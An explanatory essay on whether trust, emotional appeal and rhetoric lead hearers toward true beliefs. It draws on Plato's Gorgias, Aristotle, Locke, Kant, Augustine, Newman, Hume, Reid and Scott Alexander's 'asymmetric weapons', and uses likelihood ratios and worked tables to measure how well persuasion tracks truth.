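# Persuasion without proof: whether trust and emotional appeal track truth, and what this means for manipulation

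## What is persuasion without proof, and what would it mean for it to track truth?

Persuasion without proof is changing what someone believes or does by means other than demonstration. A demonstration is an argument, such as a proof in school geometry, whose steps the hearer can check and whose premises commit anyone who accepts them to the conclusion. People acquire few of the beliefs they act on this way. Most come from parents, doctors, newspapers and friends, from a memorable story, or from an argument that sounded right at the time. Greek writers were already arguing about this kind of influence in the fourth century BC under the heading of rhetoric, the art of public speaking, and philosophers and psychologists have continued the argument. Much of the disagreement is about whether such influence leads people to true beliefs more often than to false ones.

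Four patients come to believe that a drug works, each for a different reason. The first reads the report of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 100 of 200 patients to get the drug. Of those 100, 70 recovered, compared with 45 of the others. She calculates that chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand such trials, and concludes that either the drug works or something very unlikely happened. The second asks his doctor, who tells him that it works, and he trusts her. The third hears about a neighbour on the drug who could not climb the stairs in March and was digging his garden by June. The fourth reads a leaflet about what the disease does to people who go untreated, which leaves him frightened and quite sure that the drug works.

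Only the woman who read the trial has anything like a demonstration. She can check every step from the numbers to the conclusion, but she was not on the ward, so she has to take the numbers as testimony, meaning statements that a speaker asks others to accept on the speaker's word. The doctor's patient relied entirely on testimony, though his doctor may have read the same trial. The neighbour's recovery is only one case, and 45 in 100 recovered without the drug. The leaflet gives no evidence that the drug works, because how bad a disease is has no bearing on whether a given drug cures it. All four patients now believe the drug works, and if it does, all four are right.

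### Two results of persuasion and three means of it

Plato made an early version of this distinction in the *Gorgias*. Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, describes his art as the power to persuade juries and assemblies. Socrates replies that other arts persuade too, since whoever teaches arithmetic also persuades the pupil, and he separates the two kinds of persuasion by their results. He argues that a belief may be true or false but knowledge cannot be false, so having learnt something differs from having come to believe it, even though both result from persuasion. Gorgias agrees that one form of persuasion produces knowledge and the other produces belief without knowledge, and that courts and assemblies get the second. Socrates explains that a speaker could not teach so many people about such important matters in so short a time.

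The argument shows that courtroom persuasion can end in a false belief, but not how often it does. A crowd that reached the truth nine times in ten and one that reached it one time in ten would fall on the same side of Plato's distinction, though anyone deciding whether to listen to a speaker would want to know which crowd she was in. The point about time is also weaker than it looks, at least as a point about the subject matter, because a juror with a month might learn some of what he now has to take on trust.

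Plato's pupil Aristotle sorted persuasion by its means. Aristotle, in the *Rhetoric*, finds three of them in a speech: the character of the speaker, the frame of mind into which the speech puts the audience, and the argument, which proves something or appears to. (Whether rhetoric deserved Plato's suspicion is a further matter, on which the two men differed.)

A speaker's character persuades because people more readily believe those they think good, especially where opinions divide and certainty is out of reach. According to the article on *Aristotle's Rhetoric* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the speaker must display practical intelligence, virtue and goodwill, the last because a wise and upright adviser who cared nothing for his hearers might keep the best advice to himself. Aristotle means something narrower than trust in general, since the speaker must earn belief by what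 he says in the speech, not by his existing reputation. Aristotle also excludes witnesses, whom he groups with contracts and evidence under torture as things a speaker finds ready-made and merely uses. Persuasion without proof includes the doctor's diploma and the neighbour's recovery, though both would fall outside Aristotle's three means of persuasion.

People judge differently when they are pleased and friendly than when they are pained and hostile. The Stanford Encyclopedia article reconstructs how a speaker is supposed to arouse such feelings, using Aristotle's definition of anger as a painful desire for revenge for an undeserved slight. To make jurors angry, the speaker convinces them that there was a slight, that it was undeserved, and that a particular person is to blame. On this account, the emotion depends on what the hearers believe. The leaflet about the disease may have worked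 in the same way, and every word of it may have been accurate, but its reader went on to draw a mistaken conclusion about the drug.

Argument is the means of persuasion closest to demonstration, but Aristotle distinguishes the two. In the *Topics*, he writes that reasoning is a demonstration when it starts from premises that are true and primary, meaning believed on their own strength, or from premises known through these. It is dialectical when it starts from opinions accepted by everyone, by most people, or by the wise. The logic may be equally rigorous in both cases, but the premises differ in standing. His *Posterior Analytics*, in the Logic Museum's text, adds that the premises must be better known than the conclusion and prior to it. By that standard, no drug trial is a demonstration. In a looser sense, a demonstration only has to let the hearer check the steps. Many more arguments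 qualify, but they can lead someone from a false premise to a false conclusion. If she rejects the conclusion, though, she must also reject a premise, so she knows where to look for the mistake.

Everyday arguments seldom prove their conclusions. Aristotle observes that people deliberate about things that could turn out more than one way, so speakers have to reason from what usually happens and from signs. In his medical examples, a fever is a sure sign of illness, and he calls that kind of sign a complete proof. Fast breathing is a sign of fever, but an argument from it can be refuted even when the man really is breathing fast, because people can breathe fast without having a fever. Speakers also argue from similar cases. For example, a speaker might argue that Dionysius must be planning to become a tyrant because he is asking for a bodyguard, as Peisistratus and Theagenes did before they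 made themselves tyrants. A listener can accept every premise of that argument and still reasonably decline the conclusion.

Such arguments still persuade because, as Aristotle says in the first chapter of the *Rhetoric* (J. H. Freese's translation, on Perseus), people are most strongly convinced when they *suppose* that something has been demonstrated. An argument that only resembles a demonstration will therefore persuade as well as a real one until somebody notices the gap, so an argument that "sounded right" counts as persuasion without proof, along with trust and feeling.

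### Believing a claim and acting on it

In Plato's dialogue, Gorgias says he used to go with his brother and other doctors to visit patients who refused to take medicine or have surgery. When the doctor could not persuade them, Gorgias did, using only rhetoric. Plato does not say what these patients believed. One may have been certain that surgery would cure him but unable to face it. In that case, Gorgias changed what the patient did without changing his opinion of surgery.

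Interpreters of Aristotle describe the orator's aim differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia article holds that the aim is a judgement and not an action, since a juror judges someone else's past actions. Meszaros (2014), in *The Influence of Aristotelian Rhetoric on J.H. Newman's Epistemology*, writes that the orator aims for some action. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because the actions Meszaros lists are accusing, defending, praising, blaming, exhorting and dissuading, which are mostly things the orator does. A judgement can also lead to action, as when a vote to convict sends someone to prison.

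The distinction between belief and action matters because influence can fail at either one. A patient with a mild case may correctly hear that an operation works, then make the bad decision to have it when he would have been better off without it. A villager may make the good decision to boil her water, and so escape cholera, because she falsely believes that boiling drives out evil spirits. Truth-tracking is a property of influence on belief. For influence on action, the parallel question is how often it moves people when the act would serve them and how often when it would not. A good answer to either question does not guarantee a good answer to the other.

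### A number for truth-tracking

The metaphor of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He proposed that a belief tracks the truth when the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. He called these conditions "adherence" and "variation" (*The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*). The second condition excludes beliefs that are true by luck, because someone who is right by accident could easily have believed the same thing had it been false (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, article on *Philosophical Explanations*).

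Nozick wanted to define knowledge. Sherrilyn Roush later restated his conditions as probabilities, so that a person must be likely to believe the claim if it is true and likely not to believe it if it is false. Weatherson (2006) objected in *Tracking the Evidence* that her version makes knowledge much too easy to attain, and suggested that tracking might work better in a theory of evidence. That more modest use is enough for persuasion. We can ask how far the fact that the doctor convinced her patient counts as evidence that the drug works, without claiming that he *knows* it does.

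An influence tracks truth, then, if it persuades people of true claims more often than of false ones, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much:

L = P(persuaded if true) / P(persuaded if false)

If L is above 1, the influence tracks truth to some degree. At exactly 1 it does not track truth at all, and below 1 it favours falsehood. Aristotle's signs fit on the same scale. On his account, only people who are ill have a fever, so for fever as a sign of illness the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Fast breathing is more common with a fever than without one, so its ratio is above 1 but finite.

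To get from the ratio to a verdict on a particular claim takes one more ingredient, the odds that the claim was true before anybody argued for it. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that a claim with one chance in five of being true has odds of 1 to 4. The rule for revising them is

posterior odds = prior odds × L

In a large batch of claims, the number of true claims that win belief is the total number of true claims times the top of the fraction, and the number of false claims that win belief is the total number of false claims times the bottom. Dividing the first number by the second gives the rule.

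Here are three invented cases, each with a speaker who pushes 1,000 claims.

| Claims that are true | Persuades when true | Persuades when false | L | True claims believed | False claims believed | Share of believed claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 60% | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1 in 2 |
| 500 | 60% | 30% | 2 | 300 | 150 | 2 in 3 |
| 200 | 60% | 30% | 2 | 120 | 240 | 1 in 3 |

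A speaker who convinces a listener of 60% of true claims and 60% of false ones is fairly effective, but her success carries no information about whether a claim is true. A listener who starts at even odds should still be at even odds after she convinces him, although he will probably feel that he has made progress. If she convinces him of 60% of true claims but only 30% of false ones, his odds should rise to 2 to 1 when he is convinced. Staying unconvinced is also informative in this case. Out of 500 true and 500 false claims, 200 true ones and 350 false ones would fail to convince him, so a claim that failed to convince him has about a 36% chance of being true.

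In the last row, speakers and listeners behave as before, but only one in five claims is true. The prior odds are therefore 1 to 4, and the same ratio doubles them to 1 to 2, so two out of three of the resulting beliefs are false. Being convinced still raises the chance that a claim is true from 20% to 33%. A listener who revises his opinion by only that much makes no mistake, but he goes wrong if he treats being convinced as settling the matter.

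Persuasion can therefore mislead because the ratio is low or because too many of the claims are false, and the share of false beliefs alone doesn't show which is the cause. A speaker who persuades 30% of the time with truths and 60% of the time with falsehoods has a ratio of one half. If half her claims are true, one in three of the beliefs her audience adopts will be true, the same share as in the last row of the table. The remedies differ, however. Her listeners would do better to ignore her, or even to lean towards the opposite of what she says. The listeners in the last row have a useful signal, but it is too weak for the mix of claims they hear. When only one claim in five is true, it takes a ratio of 4 just to give a convinced listener even odds of being right.

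Both the ratio and the mix depend on the setting. A doctor may have a high ratio for claims about drugs and a ratio of about 1 for claims about house prices. Speakers partly control the mix, since they choose what to argue for, and listeners often have only a rough idea of it. The ratios of real speakers have to be measured.

### Telling true from false, and being ready to believe

One objection is that a person who wants true beliefs could more simply count what share of her beliefs are true. Roush (2020), in *Knowledge, Evidence, and Naked Statistics*, discusses a case from the philosopher Jonathan Adler that makes this objection look strong at first. One in a thousand of the widgets a factory makes is defective. Jones tests each widget with a detector that errs three times in a thousand. Smith leaves his detector in its box and approves every widget. Smith is wrong once in a thousand widgets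 and Jones three times, so Smith is the better inspector if we only count errors.

In a batch of a million widgets, 1,000 of them defective, Smith passes all the defective ones. Jones passes about 3 of them and wrongly rejects about 2,997 sound ones. Roush doesn't call either method better in itself, because that depends on which error is worse. A maker of cheap widgets may prefer Smith, while a maker of masks for health workers should hire Jones. Smith approves sound and defective widgets at the same rate, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and his approval is no evidence that a widget is sound. Jones approves 99.7% of the sound ones and 0.3% of the defective ones, which gives a ratio of about 332.

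Smith's record is good only because the factory makes few defective widgets. If a machine broke and half the widgets came out defective, he would be wrong half the time, while Jones would still be wrong three times in a thousand. A person who believes whatever she hears is in Smith's position. Among honest and well-informed neighbours, nearly all her beliefs will be true, but she has no protection against a swindler. This is the best reason to consider the ratio as well as the share of true beliefs.

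Smith and Jones differ in discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is separate from response bias, a general tendency to believe or doubt claims, whether true or false. Someone who accepts 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones has no discrimination and a bias toward belief. Someone who accepts 10% of each also has no discrimination, but is biased toward doubt.

The likelihood ratio depends on both a listener's discrimination and her response bias. Suppose she scores every claim for plausibility, and the scores of true claims and of false ones form bell curves of the same width, with the average for true claims one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) higher. That gap is her discrimination, and it stays fixed. Her response bias is the score at which she starts to believe a claim. If she sets this threshold halfway between the two averages, she accepts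 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones, a ratio of about 2.2. If she lowers it to the average for false claims, she accepts 84% and 50%, and the ratio drops to 1.7. If she raises it to the average for true claims, she accepts 50% and 16%, and the ratio rises to about 3.2. If she raises it one more standard deviation, the ratio reaches 7, but she rejects about five in six true claims.

She is still no better at telling truth from falsehood than she was at the start. A high ratio may come from skill at telling them apart or just from reluctance to believe, and to know which, we need both of the rates that went into it.

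## Is it an objection to persuasion that it serves falsehood as readily as truth?

Critics of rhetoric have complained since Plato that a good speaker can win people over to a false claim as easily as to a true one. If they are right, eloquence has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and a listener who finds a speech convincing has learnt only about the speaker. Most replies from rhetoric's defenders address a different question, whether an honest person may use it.

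### Four versions of the charge

In Plato's *Gorgias* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1925), Gorgias tells a story about persuading his brother's patients, then makes a bigger boast. He says that if an orator and a doctor competed before any city's assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it. The orator would also beat a member of any other profession, because he could speak more persuasively to a crowd on any subject.

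Socrates gets Gorgias to agree that the orator is more convincing than the doctor only to people who know no medicine. So the orator, who doesn't know medicine either, is better than the doctor at persuading others who don't. Socrates concludes that the orator need not know the truth about anything, as long as he can appear to the ignorant to know more than the experts. Gorgias doesn't mind, and asks whether it isn't a great convenience to match every profession by learning a single art.

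The boast is actually worse for rhetoric than the usual complaint. If doctors and other people spoke equally well and the assembly chose the better speaker, its choice would carry no information about who knew medicine. In the contest that Gorgias describes, the man who knows no medicine always wins. The likelihood ratio is then zero, and the citizens could find the real doctor by looking for the candidate they had just rejected. (This depends on pitting a trained speaker against an untrained one. A doctor who had studied with Gorgias would presumably do better.)

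John Locke, in Book 3 of *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690), also charges rhetoric with favouring falsehood. He exempts order and clearness, but says the rest of the art, including every figurative use of words, is for "nothing else but to insinuate wrong ideas", stir the passions and so mislead the judgement. He tolerates it in popular speeches, but not in any discourse that claims to inform. He takes the fact that rhetoric has professors and a high reputation as proof of how much people love to deceive and be deceived.

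Locke then uses a simile himself in a book meant to inform, comparing eloquence to "the fair sex" because its beauty keeps anyone from speaking against it. A few pages earlier, he compares the obscure terms around a bad doctrine to the briars and thickets around a den of robbers, which makes his point easier to grasp. Some figures of speech do help a reader understand, so his claim that they serve "nothing else" but to mislead is too strong. His complaint works better against figures that make hearers feel they have a reason when they have none.

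In section 53 of the *Critique of Judgment*, Immanuel Kant separates forceful, elegant speech from the orator's art, two things that Locke treats as one. Kant admires the first, and thinks that a clear idea with lively illustrations influences people enough without further devices. He objects to the orator's art because it wins people over before they have weighed the matter, so their judgment is not free. He rejects its use in court and in the pulpit. Because it can make vice and error attractive as easily as virtue and truth, even an honest orator's audience never quite stops suspecting that he is tricking them.

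Part of Kant's complaint doesn't depend on whether persuasion leads people to the truth. He grants that an orator may have good ends, but still holds that the art injures the hearers, since people should do what is right because it is right. An orator who persuaded people only of truths would still injure them in this way. Kant also says that great speeches move people like machines to a judgement that must lose all its weight on calm reflection. A listener could test that by waiting a day, but the test would detect weak reasons rather than false conclusions, since a true belief that rested only on a stirring speech should fade as well.

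The most influential recent version of this objection is in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017). He was answering Tim Harford and Nathan Robinson, who had concluded that facts alone do not persuade people and that their own side needed better stories and more emotional appeal. Alexander replies that the other side can tell stories too. If a health agency films a smoker who got lung cancer, a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and was then saved by tobacco-funded research. Alexander assumes that, with good film-makers, the two films will be equally convincing whatever the facts are.

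He calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon, meaning one that works better for the good side than for the bad, because logic done properly can only prove things that are true. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for both sides. He considers rhetoric symmetric too, because Martin Luther King made persuasive emotional appeals for good things and Hitler made them for bad ones. People who rely on symmetric weapons can therefore expect to win about half the time, and only by luck.

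### Used by both sides, or equally useful to both?

The examples of King and Hitler show that rhetoric can move people in either direction, but not that it does so equally well in both. In the drug trial described earlier, nearly half of the untreated patients recovered, but that figure alone does not show that the drug did nothing. Similarly, a list of false causes that orators have won shows only that rhetoric sometimes succeeds for false causes. It could still succeed five times as often for true causes as for false ones, or only one fifth as often.

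The critic needs a claim about rates to get to a ratio of 1. Alexander says there is no reason to think good people are consistently better at rhetoric than bad people. That is plausible enough as a claim about how talent is spread, but it leaves open whether two equally talented speakers do equally well when one defends a true claim and the other a false one. Whether rhetoric is symmetric in his sense depends on this second question, and there he offers the assumption about the two films.

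### The defence from misuse

Gorgias expects somebody to blame teachers of rhetoric for what their pupils do. He answers that rhetoric is like boxing. If a man learns to box and then hits his father and mother, that is no reason to hate his trainer or drive him out of the city, because the trainer taught the skill for use against enemies and wrongdoers.

This is a fairly good argument about blame, though it would be weaker for a trainer who knew what the pupil had in mind. It does not help the audience, however. Winning a boxing match does not show that the winner was in the right, and if speeches are like punches, neither does winning a debate. Gorgias defends rhetoric with the same comparison that Alexander later uses against it. The comparison also flatters rhetoric, because people know when they have been punched but not when they have been successfully misled.

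Socrates attacks the defence by asking what happens to pupils who arrive knowing nothing of justice, and Gorgias says that he would teach them that too. Socrates replies that whoever has learnt building is a builder, so whoever has learnt justice must be just, and a just man never wants to do wrong. It follows that no pupil of Gorgias could misuse rhetoric, yet Gorgias had assumed in the boxing argument that some would. The weak step is the comparison with building, since plenty of people know what justice requires and don't do it. Gorgias could also have avoided the contradiction by dropping his claim to teach justice. Socrates shows that Gorgias is inconsistent, but he doesn't refute the point about the trainer.

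Aristotle concedes in the *Rhetoric* that a person who uses the power of speech unjustly may do great harm. He replies that people can misuse every good thing except virtue, and most of all the most useful things, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia article on the *Rhetoric*, he also wrote in the *Politics* about demagogues of his own day who used a certain style of rhetoric to overthrow democracies. Some readers can't believe that a moral philosopher would write a neutral handbook, and the article responds by distinguishing the function of the art from its uses. The function is to see what is persuasive on any question, and persuasive points may exist on both sides. How people ought to use that ability is a matter for ethics.

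This shows that rhetoric isn't a bad thing to have just because it has harmful uses. But the argument gives a hearer nothing more than the boxing argument does, because a general's victory is no evidence that his cause was just. If rhetoric belongs on a list with strength and generalship, its likelihood ratio may well be 1, meaning that it is as likely to persuade when the claim is false as when it is true.

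Aristotle also wants students of rhetoric to be able to argue both sides of a question, so that they see the facts clearly and can answer an opponent who argues unfairly. He does not want them to argue both sides in practice, because nobody should persuade people of what is wrong. Someone who has built a few bad arguments should be quicker to recognise one, so teaching rhetoric widely could make audiences better at telling good arguments from bad, even if no individual speech became more reliable. Aristotle gives no evidence that the training has this effect.

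### The defence from need

In Book IV of *On Christian Doctrine*, Augustine agrees with the critics that rhetoric can serve either truth or falsehood, but he concludes that defenders of truth should use it too. Otherwise, he argues, liars would know how to make an audience friendly and attentive and would tell their falsehoods briefly, clearly and plausibly, while honest people told the truth in a way that was tedious, hard to follow and hard to believe.

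Suppose, for illustration, that plain speech convinces an audience of 40% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and that rhetoric raises both rates by 20 percentage points.

| Who uses rhetoric | Persuades when true | Persuades when false | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Only speakers with false claims | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| All speakers | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

If the liars are going to use rhetoric anyway, Augustine is right that honest speakers should use it as well. Their audience gains by it, because being convinced goes from meaning nothing to meaning something. But the audience would be better off still if everybody spoke plainly. In this example rhetoric has no truth advantage of its own, and whatever information remains in the last row comes from the plain speech underneath. (If rhetoric doubled both rates instead of adding to them, the last row would return to a ratio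 of 2, so the size of the loss depends on how rhetoric combines with the rest of what a speaker says.)

Aristotle would have preferred the top row, at least in court. He praises the Areopagus, an Athenian court that forbade talk about anything off the point, and says that if all courts had such rules, the rhetoric handbook writers of his day would have nothing to say. Augustine's advice makes more sense in a newspaper or at a dinner table, where nobody can enforce a rule like that. Alexander agrees with Augustine to the extent that he tells readers to use symmetric weapons because the other side will, but he warns them not to mistake these weapons for a long-term solution.

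Augustine's argument presupposes that the speaker already knows which side is true. A liar or a sincerely mistaken person can make the same argument, so it doesn't help the audience tell whether a speaker is right. But Augustine does ask his ideal teacher for more than skill. The teacher prefers to please through what he says rather than how he says it, thinks a thing is better said the truer it is, and lives an upright life that protects him from contempt. An audience can check to some extent whether he lives that way. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, Aristotle's speakers need only present themselves as virtuous, whether or not they are.

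The theologian John Henry Newman thought that truth would need more than argument even if there were no liars to compete with. He put St Ambrose's line that God did not choose to save his people by dialectic on the title page of *An Essay in aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870). The book distinguishes notional assent, which is accepting an abstract proposition, from real assent, which is accepting something one grasps as a concrete thing or image. Newman holds that persons, images and deeds move people, and that abstract conclusions rarely do. He had already argued in an Oxford sermon of 1832 that religious truth has lasted mainly through the personal influence of people who lived by it, and much less through books and arguments.

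A smoker may agree for twenty years that cigarettes cause cancer, then quit the week his brother falls ill. In Newman's terms, his notional assent has become a real one. A single case adds very little to the statistics he already accepted, but his brother's illness gave him a motive to act on a belief he had long had good grounds for.

If Newman is right about what moves people, anyone who wants them to act on the truth has to offer them more than proofs, which is a strong justification for vivid speech. But real assent gets its force from being concrete, and false claims can be concrete too. The story of the neighbour who was digging his garden by June can produce real assent to a drug that does nothing. Such a story is useful when the belief behind it already rests on evidence, but the person it moves cannot tell from the strength of her feeling whether the belief has that support.

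### Is truth naturally stronger?

Only one of the classical replies, Aristotle's, would entitle a hearer to treat her own conviction as evidence. He says that true and better things are by nature "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in", and he thinks people have a sufficient instinct for truth and usually arrive at it. If so, persuasion has a likelihood ratio above 1, meaning that a hearer is more likely to be persuaded of a claim if it is true than if it is false. Locke, though hostile to eloquence, believed something similar. He writes that untruth is unacceptable to the human mind, so absurd doctrines have no defence except obscurity. Yet he also thinks that people love being deceived. These views are consistent only if people reject falsehoods they see plainly but enjoy the language that disguises them.

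Aristotle does not say in that chapter why truth should be easier to believe. One possible reason is that events leave traces, so a speaker who is right tends to have more witnesses and documents on her side, and she does not have to keep an invented story consistent. But a speaker who makes things up can choose whatever will appeal most to the audience. Harford, in the article that Alexander was answering, observes that important truths are often stale and dull, while more engaging claims are easy to manufacture. Both effects are probably real, but neither Aristotle nor his critics had measured which one is larger, or in which subjects.

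Aristotle also states the claim in a way that makes it hard to refute. He says that truth and justice naturally prevail, so when judges decide wrongly, the speakers who lost must be at fault. On a strict reading, no number of wrong verdicts could count against him, because he could always blame them on bad advocacy. To test this, someone would have to give true and false claims to equally skilled speakers and count how often each kind succeeded.

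Even if true claims persuade more often than false ones when speakers are equally skilled, that would not settle whether a hearer should trust her own conviction. Suppose that equally skilled speakers convince people of 60% of true claims and 50% of false ones, a ratio of 1.2. Now suppose that people who make false claims are, on average, better speakers, perhaps because they need to be or because they can pay for it, and that this raises their success rate by 15 percentage points, to 65%. The ratio falls to about 0.92. Aristotle would still be right that truth has an advantage when skill is equal, but a hearer who took her conviction as a sign of truth would be misled, because it would now be weak evidence that the claim was false.

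Aristotle expects truth to win only when people argue to the point before hearers who care about getting the answer right. He trusts the political assembly, where people decide about their own vital interests and can guard against irrelevance. He worries more about jurors, who judge other people's affairs, listen for their own satisfaction, and "surrender themselves to the disputants instead of judging between them". He says that moving a juror to anger, envy or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it.

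His next chapter nevertheless lists stirring emotion among the proper means of persuasion, and scholars disagree about how to reconcile the two chapters. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes one view, which it associates with Christof Rapp, that argument is central and the other means mostly help the speaker get the arguments across. Jamie Dow holds instead that each means must itself give the hearers a good ground for their conviction. If Dow is right, rhetoric as Aristotle intended it ought to track truth in all its parts, including emotion, but much of what sways crowds would not qualify as rhetoric in that sense.

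### Is argument any better?

Alexander uses a parable to explain the appeal of an asymmetric weapon. Sally is a psychiatrist whose patient believes he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. She cannot force treatment on him, because he is an important politician and might have her committed instead. So she proposes that they both take the medication, and he agrees because he thinks it will cure her. The pill cures whichever of them is deluded, which Alexander says is Sally half the time. Likewise, people who disagree can adopt a fair method of debate because each side expects it to favour them.

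The parable assumes that the pill works. Alexander says that argument favours the right side in ideal conditions, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, and he concedes that such conditions may never occur in real life. His minimum standards for a useful debate are milder but still demanding. Two people must choose to talk in the hope of getting something out of it, respect each other, accept that they may be wrong, do without a cheering audience, and stick to the question. When he searched for examples of people debating supporters of Donald Trump, he found strangers shouting at each other at what looked like a rally. He admits that even a proper debate works slowly, wins partial victories, and reaches only people who are willing to talk in good faith and able to follow the issues.

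Locke says that argument went bad in the universities because men won reputation by their skill in disputing. They refined and confused the meanings of words so that they always had a reply. Victory went to whoever had the last word, whether or not it was true, and some philosophers were subtle enough to prove that snow was black. These disputants would all have said that they were using logic, but that doesn't protect an audience that can't tell logic from a good imitation.

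This shows that Alexander's comparison is unfair. He judges logic by what it achieves "when done right" but rhetoric by what Hitler did with it. Rhetoric done right would also favour the truth. Kant himself describes a speaker he could respect, with clear insight into the facts, a rich command of language and a heart in sympathy with what is good. How far logic and rhetoric differ as people ordinarily use them is an open question. Alexander can fairly answer that logic has its own standards for being done right, so a hearer may catch a mistake without already knowing the answer, whereas nothing in a moving speech shows whether the speaker has his facts straight. That difference is real, but it helps only hearers who can check the reasoning.

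Alexander also blurs the line between argument and emotional appeal himself. He says that even someone who hates fascists because one of them killed his brother is relying on a compressed argument, which generalises from a single case to what fascists do. That person's grief and anger carry some evidence, though only from one case. Alexander also says that when the better side has the bigger army, its advantage in violence comes from the arguments that won people over in the first place. A moving story can likewise get its advantage from the facts, and it will favour the truth to the extent that a speaker with the facts against him would have had trouble telling it.

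A different objection is that some weapons are worse than symmetric ones. According to the *Asymmetric Weapons* page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, Davis Kingsley warns that a method can also be asymmetric in favour of the bad side. If Harford is right that inventions are more engaging than facts, storytelling is such a method, and people who use it for good causes face worse odds than the even ones Alexander supposes.

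Alexander's case for careful argument survives most of these objections because it needs only a small advantage. He calculates that convincing 2% of people would have reversed three of the four American presidential elections before he wrote. He also imagines a thousand trustworthy people taking readings at different points in a hurricane and averaging them, so that the gusts cancel out. The arithmetic supports him when people err independently. If each of 1,001 such people is right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time, and with 10,001 people the figure is about 98%. But if they all took their opinion from the same documentary, the majority is right only 51% of the time, the same as any one of them.

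The oldest difficulty for Alexander's distinction appears in the *Gorgias*. Socrates establishes that the orator beats the doctor before an ignorant audience but would lose to him before people who know medicine. The two men could give the same speeches to both audiences, so whether a weapon is symmetric depends on the audience as well as the weapon. A technical argument that favours the truth among specialists may favour only the more confident speaker among everyone else. But people who cannot judge what either man says about medicine could still choose better by asking which of them had ever cured anyone.

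## Do trusted speakers lead their hearers to the truth?

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought people should check all testimony against experience, as they do when they ask which of two would-be doctors has ever cured anyone. In "Of Miracles", a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argues that people have grounds to believe a witness only because they have found by experience that such reports usually match the facts. His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people may trust what others tell them from the start and need a reason only to doubt it. Philosophers still argue about which was right. Psychologists have tried to measure how well hearers pick out the speakers who deserve belief.

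### Earned trust and default trust

Hume imagines a man who says he saw someone rise from the dead. Hume asks whether it is more probable that the man "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened. He will believe the story only if it would be a greater miracle for it to be false than for it to be true.

The rule for revising odds supports the same conclusion. Suppose a witness would certainly report an event if it happened, and would report it one time in a thousand, through dishonesty or error, if it did not. Her report has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which means it multiplies the odds of the event by 1,000. If she reports that a neighbour won a raffle, and the odds of that were 1 to 50 beforehand, they rise to 20 to 1. If she reports a resurrection, and the odds were 1 to a billion, they rise only to 1 to a million. She is equally reliable both times, so a hearer who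 asks only whether she is honest will believe both reports, even though the second is almost certainly false.

Few people could meet Hume's standard for most of what they believe. A man knows his date of birth because his parents told him. If he checks his birth certificate, he is relying on a registrar, who relied on his parents. Much of his evidence that people are reliable also came from other people.

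Reid's alternative was theological. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) describes his view that God gave people matching dispositions to speak the truth and to believe what others say, which he called the principles of veracity and credulity. Later philosophers have defended default trust without appealing to God. David Lewis and Donald Davidson argued that a common language would be impossible unless people generally used it truthfully. Tyler Burge compared the way language preserves content between people to the way memory preserves it within one person. He concluded that a hearer may accept any intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Locke had gone to the other extreme, writing that other men's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true.

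The argument from language doesn't show that speakers are truthful about the particular matter on which a hearer trusts them. A car dealer who shares a language with his customers can speak truthfully all week about the weather, his children and football, and still lose them money by lying only about the car he is selling.

Reid has to rely on speakers to tell the truth, because a hearer who believes everything screens out no falsehoods. Hume wants her to filter what she hears, which helps only if she can tell true claims from false ones.

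### Can hearers tell whom to believe?

Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which check what others say for plausibility and check speakers for competence and honesty. On their account, hearers need these checks because their interests can conflict with those of speakers. A hearer wants true information, whereas a speaker wants to produce some effect on the hearer and does best with whatever statement produces it, true or false. If hearers had lost more from lies than they gained from truths, they would have stopped listening long ago. Since people still talk all the time, hearers must be able to adjust their trust well enough to gain more than they lose.

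They compare this to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also keep track of where others are heading, mostly without noticing, and take more care around someone absent-minded or aggressive. This vigilance is compatible with a great deal of trust and rules out only blind trust.

Some well-known experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to show that people believe a statement before they check it. Participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal indicating whether it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false definitions as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that it didn't matter to the participants whether a monishna was a star. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with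 statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. So people may check information that matters to them even if they are careless about information that doesn't.

Young children are also less gullible than adults often assume. At 16 months they notice when somebody misuses a familiar word, and by age two they often contradict statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, later argued in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are generally good at working out whom to trust and what to believe.

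The philosopher Kourken Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), accepts that people watch for deception but denies that they are very good at spotting it. He points out that in the experiments with children, researchers told the children that a puppet was kind, or mean, or a "big liar", or let them watch it make mistakes. Children of four and over used that information, although three-year-olds went on believing the puppet that the researchers had called a liar. These results show that children distrust a speaker they already know to be unreliable, but not that children, or anyone else, can recognise an unreliable stranger.

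Michaelian's own explanation of why testimony works is close to Reid's. Apart from a few prolific liars, most people are honest most of the time, so most of what hearers believe is true even if they filter badly. Checking what a speaker says takes effort, and questioning them closely is rude. Michaelian thinks that people seldom check, and that checking adds little to the reliability of testimony.

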